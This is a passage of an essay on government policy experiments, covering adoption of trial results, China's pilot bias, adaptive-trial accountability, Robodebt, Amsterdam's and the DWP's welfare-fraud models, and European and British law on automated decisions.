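Even if a trial's effect would hold more widely, it does no good unless the policy is adopted. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested version in 27 per cent of cases, although the new letters and emails should have been easy to adopt. City staff had helped to design them, and they were cheap, had political clearance and had been tested on the city's own residents.

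The results made surprisingly little difference to which versions cities adopted. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the versions with a significant gain, and 25 per cent of those that had done worse than the control group. Adoption rose from 17 per cent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent for the third with the largest, though in a sample this size the difference could be due to chance. Cities were also somewhat more likely to adopt a version if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there.

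The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. If the trial changed an existing message, the city adopted the new version 67 per cent of the time (14 of 21 trials). If the trial created a new message, the city adopted it 12 per cent of the time (6 of 52) and otherwise generally sent nothing. Researchers and behavioural-unit staff had predicted a difference of 11 percentage points, not 55. The gap remained when the team compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a date and someone assigned to send it, so changing the wording is easy, whereas a new letter needs a manager to assign someone to it.

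If the cities had adopted every version that worked, the outcomes they cared about would have risen by 2.7 percentage points on average. The actual improvement was about 0.9 points, a third of that. When the team asked city employees what would help, the employees mostly chose having leaders make adoption a priority, while stronger evidence and reminders came last.

Information can still help when the policy is simple and officials have not heard of it. In Brazil, the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited a random group of mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. A year or more later, the invited mayors' towns were about 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimate that the information had more influence in towns that already sent taxpayers some kind of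 message, as in the American cities. Hjort's team also found that officials would pay for research findings and valued larger studies more. On average, though, the officials did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, which would worry Deaton and Cartwright.

A live trial is easier to turn into policy if it runs inside a system that the office already uses. By the end of an adaptive trial, most people are getting the winning version, so the office can keep it without a new decision or budget. For the same reason, the version will stay in place after it has stopped working unless somebody checks.

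### Pilots that were bound to succeed

Since the 1980s, China's central ministries have tried most major reforms in selected areas before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these experiments, on subjects ranging from carbon trading to crop insurance. About 54 per cent led to a national policy, twice the rate at which American cities adopted the letters they had tested.

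However, in more than 80 per cent of the experiments, the test areas were better off than other areas. Ambitious local politicians volunteered, and ministers favoured areas run by their allies. Such incentives account for nearly half of the bias towards better-off areas. Local governments also tried harder during a test, spending almost 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, and this extra spending did not appear when the policy went national.

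A pilot can mislead if its test counties differ from the rest of the country. In an invented example, a training policy raises employment by 6 percentage points in rich counties and by 1 point in poor ones. If 80 per cent of the test counties are rich, the pilot will show a gain of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1, or 5 points. If only 40 per cent of the country's counties are rich, the national gain will be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1, or 3 points. An analyst with records from each county can correct this by weighting the results to match the national mix of rich and poor counties, provided some test counties are poor. The extra effort that goes into a pilot is harder to correct for, since no county in the pilot behaved as it would under a routine policy.

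Wang and Yang find that the central government did not account for either problem. Experiments were more likely to become national policy if they took place in richer areas, or in areas that happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the test, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy. Once a policy went national, the places that resembled the test areas gained most from it, which tends to favour regions that were already ahead.

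The obvious remedy is to choose the test areas by lot, as Campbell proposed in 1969. Officials who need volunteers can recruit more areas than they can use and choose among them at random, which gives a fair comparison but only among areas that volunteered. Neither method stops officials from putting extra effort into the test areas, so auditors should compare the money and staff there with what a national programme could provide. China now has less local variation to learn from. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) conclude in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced the adaptation of policies to local conditions, often at an economic cost.

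### Checking the policy once everyone has it

A government can find out whether an effect has survived by leaving a small random group on the old version when it extends the new one. The group can be smaller than in the trial, because the comparison group is now nearly the whole country and adds almost no error of its own. The sample-size formula loses its factor of two:

n held back ≈ 8p(1 − p)/d²

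For the tax office, with 17.5 per cent responding to the old letter and a gain of 1.4 points from the new one, this means keeping about 5,900 people on the old letter, rather than having 11,800 on each version. The result is about 83 fewer payments. To find out whether the gain has fallen by half, the office must detect a change of 0.7 points. Even if it treats the trial's estimate as exact, that takes about 23,600 people on the old letter and results in about 330 fewer payments.

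This does little harm with letters, but it is unacceptable with a payment that hungry families need. If the government has to extend such a payment in stages anyway, the areas still waiting can serve as the comparison. The comparison ends when the last area joins, so officials should decide beforehand how long each stage must last to show the outcome they care about. Kenya's ministry could have hired its 18,000 teachers in stages and learned within a year or two whether they were raising test scores.

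### Disagreements about goals

Some disputes continue after everyone accepts the results, because people want different things from the policy. The tutor in Sierra Leone raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average, but pupils who started one standard deviation above average in maths gained about 0.45, while those who started one below gained about 0.06. A minister who wants the highest average should buy the tutor, but one who wants to narrow the gap between strong and weak pupils might spend the money on small-group teaching for the weak.

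A larger trial would not make the ministers agree on goals, but it might show that they need not choose between them. Google and Fab AI say they want the tutor to help weaker pupils most, and suspect that low motivation and poor reading hold those pupils back. If a redesigned version helped weaker and stronger pupils equally, the ministers' disagreement would matter less. Trials help in this way when the goals conflict only because of the versions available.

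The American income experiments were harder to judge because people disagreed about what the drop in men's work meant. Some counted it as lost output, and others as time that parents could spend with their children or on finding a better job. Researchers could measure how families used the time, but not how much an hour at home was worth compared with an hour's wages. The answer depends on a judgement about the purpose of the payment, and on who pays for it.

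Officials can often tell whether a dispute is about facts or values by asking each side, before the trial, what result would change its mind. Senator Moynihan supported a guaranteed income until he read that it seemed to break up marriages, so his position rested partly on a factual belief that a trial could test. Somebody who thinks the state should never pay people who could work will oppose the policy even if nobody in the trial works less. A trial is still useful to legislators in between, but more data won't persuade the convinced opponents, so the policy's supporters will have to outvote them.

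Measuring too few outcomes can hide such a dispute. A trial of a larger child benefit will make the benefit look bad if it records only employment, and good if it records only child poverty. If officials measure both, they may find that for every 1,000 families, 30 leave poverty and 10 parents stop working. Ministers then have to defend their choice in public, knowing what each side would lose. In a trial with fixed shares, officials can report the two outcomes separately and leave legislators to weigh them, but this is harder in an adaptive trial because its algorithm needs a single score to maximise.

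## Answering for a policy that keeps changing

People subject to a policy can ask the government what the rule is, who chose it and why, and can appeal if officials apply it wrongly. Parliament, courts and auditors can check the answers. Governments developed these safeguards for policies that stay the same for years, but an adaptive trial can change how it treats people every week.

### When the shares change every Monday

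Suppose a benefits office tries four meeting timetables for jobseekers, and every Monday an algorithm resets the share of new claimants assigned to each. In the week of 9 March, it assigns 62 per cent of them to the strictest timetable. One of these claimants misses a meeting, loses a week's benefit and appeals. The tribunal hears her case in October, when the algorithm has almost stopped using that timetable.

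The office could have told her beforehand how it assigns people to timetables, though not which one she would get. The procedure stays fixed while the weekly shares change, so officials can publish the four timetables, the minimum share for each, the formula and the goal before the trial starts. Publication also matters in law. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign offenders under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. If officials rewrite a timetable or change the formula during the trial, they have changed the procedure and need to publish the new version.

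If the claimant asks why she got the strict timetable, the answer is that it had a 62 per cent chance of being assigned and her random number fell within that range. This explains her assignment but does not justify it. The assignment is justified because nobody knew which timetable worked best, a minister had chosen a goal and the law allowed the trial. The office can't get these reasons from the algorithm's output, so somebody has to write them down.

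The tribunal can easily decide whether she had a good reason to miss the meeting. To decide whether the office should have put her on the strict timetable, it needs the results as they stood on 9 March. If those results already met the office's own condition for withdrawing the timetable, she has a good case. If staff overwrote the figures every Monday, the tribunal can't check whether the condition had been met.

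It is also harder to say who is responsible. A minister approves the trial, an analyst picks the formula, a contractor writes the code, and last month's results determine what share of people get each version of the policy this month. British benefit law has allowed computers to decide claims since 1998, provided a government officer is responsible for the computer's operation. An office running an adaptive trial could publish the job title of the officer responsible for its system.

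MPs struggle to hold departments to account even for ordinary digital programmes. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that poor data on digital spending stops the government from holding those responsible to account, and that the government's plan for digital government has no overall measures of success. If an algorithm changes the shares every week, a committee that questions a minister about it once a year has 52 different sets of shares to cover.

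### Who sets the goal

Someone has to decide what goes into the score that an adaptive algorithm maximises. Take two versions of a larger child benefit, with invented results for every 1,000 families compared with the existing benefit. The score is the number of families who leave poverty, minus the number of parents who stop work multiplied by a weight:

| Version | Families who leave poverty | Parents who stop work | Score with a weight of 1 | Score with a weight of 2 |
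|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger payment | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Smaller payment with a bonus for working | 18 | 2 | 16 | 14 |

The larger payment scores higher with a weight of 1, and the bonus scores higher with a weight of 2. They tie at 1.5, where both score 15. In a country with 500,000 eligible families, raising the weight from 1.4 to 1.6 would leave 6,000 more families in poverty and keep 4,000 more parents in work.

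An analyst who enters a weight of 1 because it looks neutral has decided that one parent's job is worth one family's escape from poverty, and that decision belongs to ministers. Ministers who dislike setting such a weight can set a limit instead, for example that no more than 5 parents in 1,000 may stop work. The bonus is the better policy under that limit, but the larger payment is better under a limit of 10, so the limit is a value judgement too.

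The weight has to be chosen before the second wave, when it starts to affect families. With fixed shares, the choice could wait until the end. If ministers change the weight in the fourth month, the office can recalculate the scores only if it has stored the two outcomes separately.

Maximilian Kasy, an economist who helped develop exploration sampling, considers the choice of goal the central political question about AI. In his 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, he argues that AI systems maximise a measure that somebody has picked, so the important conflict is between the people who pick it and everyone affected by the results. The people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy usually pick the measure. Kasy wants the people a system affects to control it democratically. A ministry could apply this by asking an assembly of parents and taxpayers, drawn by lot, to set the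 weight in the child benefit trial.

Some critics doubt that people should have to agree on goals. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that politicians can often agree on a policy while disagreeing about what it is for. One legislator may back the bonus because it rewards work and another because it raises poor families' incomes. If they have to agree on the weight first, they may not pass any policy. Kasy's supporters can reply that an adaptive algorithm needs a weight anyway, and that an analyst will choose it if legislators don't. This is a good argument for democratic control of adaptive trials, but also for using fixed shares when legislators can't agree.

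Others worry about how officials would use such an assembly. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning* (2020) that organisations can consult people after making a decision to make it look legitimate. Majorities can also be harsh towards people who depend on benefits. Letting only those affected decide does not solve this, because taxpayers are affected too, and somebody has to choose how many seats each group gets. Even so, debating the weight openly gives people a chance to object to it, which they lack if it is buried in the code.

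### Learning or losing sight of the aim

In Britain's Test, Learn and Grow programme, the people running the trials change the policy themselves, and sometimes its goal. The Government Outcomes Lab (GO Lab) at Oxford University is evaluating the programme and described its first year in 2026. Local teams start with a problem, such as poor children's services, and change their approach as evidence comes in. They may also conclude that they misunderstood the problem.

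An evaluator who treats a changing policy as a single policy can get a meaningless answer. Suppose a team changes its service every four months, and the three versions change school attendance by 0, −2 and +5 percentage points. The average effect over the year is one point, which no version produced. The ministry would want to extend the last version, but it has only four months of data on it.

The GO Lab therefore studies a few teams closely, recording what they knew and when, and surveys all the teams repeatedly. It keeps its main survey questions and standards of evidence the same so that it can measure change. It has not yet begun to measure the programme's impact, because that analysis needs a service that has stopped changing. The lab is still working out which sites might allow it.

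The evaluation's closeness to the teams also makes it less independent. The evaluators report every four months so that teams can still use the findings, but once a team acts on a finding, the evaluators are partly judging their own work. Evaluators who waited until the end would be more independent, but their findings might come too late for anyone to use.

The GO Lab's hardest question is when a change of course is learning and when it is drift from the team's aim. A team that visits families to improve school attendance, finds that few people open the door, and switches to text messages has learned something. If attendance still doesn't improve and the team starts reporting how much parents like the messages, it has replaced its aim with an easier one. The team could call both changes adaptation in its annual report. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what the target was at each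 point and whether the team had seen the results when it changed the target.

The Treasury's annex offers a partial remedy. Voisey and colleagues tell teams to agree decision criteria before testing begins and to document every change formally, because otherwise teams may give early good news more weight than later bad news. Teams should also decide in advance what evidence would justify continuing, so that they don't carry on just because they have already spent time on the work.

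This works less well when the team changes its mind about the problem, because the old criteria may no longer make sense. The team then needs new criteria, and its record should show who approved them and which results that person had already seen. The advice also needs adjusting for algorithms, because four timetables with weekly shares produce 208 figures a year, and no committee will discuss each one. Officials can approve the formula and its limits once, let the software log the shares, and meet only when somebody wants to change the formula, the versions or the goal.

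### Robodebt, a simple rule that nobody stopped

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no learning algorithm, and its rule hardly changed. It shows that a government can keep applying an unlawful rule for a long time even when the arithmetic is simple.

From 2015 the government compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that benefit claimants had reported every fortnight. If the two differed and the claimant did not explain why, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under an invented rule that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate a debt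 of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,525 in total, although she owes nothing.

Staff examined about 20,000 such discrepancies a year before the government automated the process. It then sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and claimants had to find old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal said the same when they cancelled individual debts. The government did not take these cases to a higher court, where a defeat would have affected the whole scheme, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. Each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the government kept sending letters to others.

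The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The public service regulator later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

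The government could have discovered the problem cheaply by having staff check 500 randomly chosen debts against payslips before sending any letters. If a quarter of the debts had been wrong, staff could have estimated the error rate to within about four percentage points. But ministers judged the scheme by the money it would recover, and that total included false debts.

### Amsterdam's model, which the city dropped

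Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its own model for detecting welfare fraud, before relying on it, and dropped it because of the results. *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined the model and published their account in June 2025. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more applications with mistakes or fraud. It spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on outside consultants.

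Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses. They left out nationality, sex and age. The first version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers gave different weights to the past cases until most of the gap disappeared.

In spring 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications over three months. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It also had a new bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project that November.

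The pilot was too small to measure the unfairness precisely. If the model wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of 800 men and 800 women, the gap between the two groups' rates would have to exceed 2.5 percentage points before officials could rule out chance. Officials could make the decision without that precision, because a model that leads to more investigations without finding more fraud has failed at its purpose.

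A council that represents welfare recipients opposed the model before the pilot because it objected to treating applicants as suspects. The city consulted the council but went ahead, and stopped only when the figures were bad. That supports Sloane's criticism of consultation. If the model had outperformed the caseworkers, the recipients' objection would have been just as strong, and the city would probably have overruled it.

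### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now running a similar test. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reports that the department is testing a model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

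These checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, are meant to find out whether people receive the correct amount. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a claim at risk of being wrong may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. Being chosen is itself a burden because claimants must send in evidence such as bank statements, and the department can stop payments to people who don't.

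A month before the news report, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for groups such as disabled people. The reply, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), gave no rates and stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement can be true while the department tests a model that selects claims for review. A review may lead to a fraud investigation but is not one itself, so an MP who wants to know about the model has to ask about reviews.

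The department's record with an earlier model shows why the rates matter. That model flagged risky requests for advances, which are loans to new claimants. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, it directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £700 per request. The department said that better controls in general had prevented far more fraud. In 2024, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal assessment which found that the model picked people for investigation at unequal rates by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

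A department spokesperson told the Big Issue that staff always make the final decision on fraud, but this does not protect people from what happens before that decision. The news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* describes how the department used to put flagged claims on hold while officials investigated. A welfare charity told the Big Issue that suspensions by the review team could last for months. The department stopped routinely suspending flagged claims after complaints from claimants and politicians, and MPs learned of the change when an official mentioned it to a committee.

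The National Audit Office concluded in *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026) that the department experiments in valuable ways and uses small tests to improve its innovations before extending them, but should apply good practice more consistently. For the new model, good practice would include a control group. If 2,500 of 10,000 claims picked by the model contained errors, compared with 150 of 1,000 picked at random, Parliament would know that the model finds errors in 25 per cent of reviews and random selection finds them in 15 per cent. The department could publish both rates by age, disability and nationality without revealing how the model works.

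### The law on automated decisions in late 2026

European and British law give people special protection when a computer makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. An adaptive trial usually assigns people to versions of a policy without an official considering each case, so whether the law applies depends on how much the version matters to the person. A choice between two amounts of benefit is probably important enough, but a choice between two reminder letters is probably too minor.

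Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions about people, as *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes. A government can make them if a law authorises it and protects people's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A benefit office whose staff sign every decision could therefore still fall under Article 22 if they nearly always follow the model. In 2025 the court added that people can ask for an understandable account of the procedure actually applied to them. A ministry running an adaptive trial can give that account only if it has kept a record of the share of people assigned to each version of the policy that week.

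The AI Act will add more duties, but most have not yet started. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk benefit systems. The EU postponed the date partly because the technical standards were late, and it had published only one of them by October. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave the EU more time.

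From that date, a public authority that uses a high-risk system will have to assess its effects on people's rights beforehand, assign people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for the claimant in the example, whose appeal took seven months. If the provider of a system that keeps learning describes the possible changes in its first assessment, the Act doesn't require a new one each time they happen. This is much like approving a formula in advance and letting the weekly shares vary.

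Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that British law used to ban significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, but has mostly allowed them with safeguards since 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in many benefit claims.

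In its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the Public Law Project objected that the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data are involved. Much now depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO (2026), the British data protection regulator, reported in a draft impact assessment from May that organisations were applying the idea inconsistently. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, listed its guidance on automated decisions as still to come on 13 November.

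The draft guidance could treat fixed and adaptive trials differently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that systems fall outside the rules on automated decisions if they only apply a rule a person has already set. A lottery that sends half of all claimants to each version may fit this description. An adaptive algorithm is less likely to fit, because it works out itself what share of claimants gets each version. A cautious ministry would offer the safeguards in both cases.

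Human intervention can weaken a trial if officials handle it badly. People who object to their version and get moved are likely to differ from those who stay, so analysts should count everyone under the version they were first assigned, as the French study of job coaching did. If 5 per cent of one group moves to the other version, the measured difference shrinks by about 5 per cent, and the trial needs about 11 per cent more people to detect it as reliably.

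### The record an auditor should be able to open

In Britain, central government departments are supposed to publish a description of each algorithm that has a significant influence on decisions about the public. A single description can't show what an adaptive trial did to a particular person on a particular day. An auditor or tribunal would need a file with at least these entries, here for the trial of four timetables:

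| Entry | What the office stores | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The full text of each timetable, and every edit with its date and author | Whether claimants got the timetable that officials had approved |
| Goal | The outcomes, their weights, and any change to them | Whether somebody changed the goal after seeing results |
| Assignment probabilities | The chance of each timetable for every person, the random number, and the version of the code | Whether the algorithm followed its published formula |
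| Dates | When each share took effect and when each result arrived | What the office knew when it assigned someone |
| Approval | The post of the official who approved each item, with the legal advice | Who has to answer, and whether a lawyer had objected |
| Stopping rule | The evidence that would end the trial or withdraw a timetable, set before the start | Whether officials stopped too early or carried on after harm appeared |

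The office has to save the results as they stood each Monday, because staff later correct benefit records. Otherwise an auditor who reruns the code will get different shares even if nobody did anything wrong. With 1,000 new claimants a week, a year of assignments is 52,000 lines, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

Auditors should have the whole file, but the office can't make it public because it contains personal data and, in a fraud trial, would help people evade the checks. The office can publish the goal, the approvals and the stopping rule at the start, and the weekly shares a few months late so that people can't time their claims to get the timetable they prefer.

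An auditor can also check the log against the benefit records. Suppose the log shows that each of 1,000 new claimants in a week had a 62 per cent chance of getting the strict timetable. About 620 of them should have got it, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 30 by chance. If the records show 675, that would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 weeks, and the auditor should ask whether staff were overriding the algorithm that week or the log is wrong.
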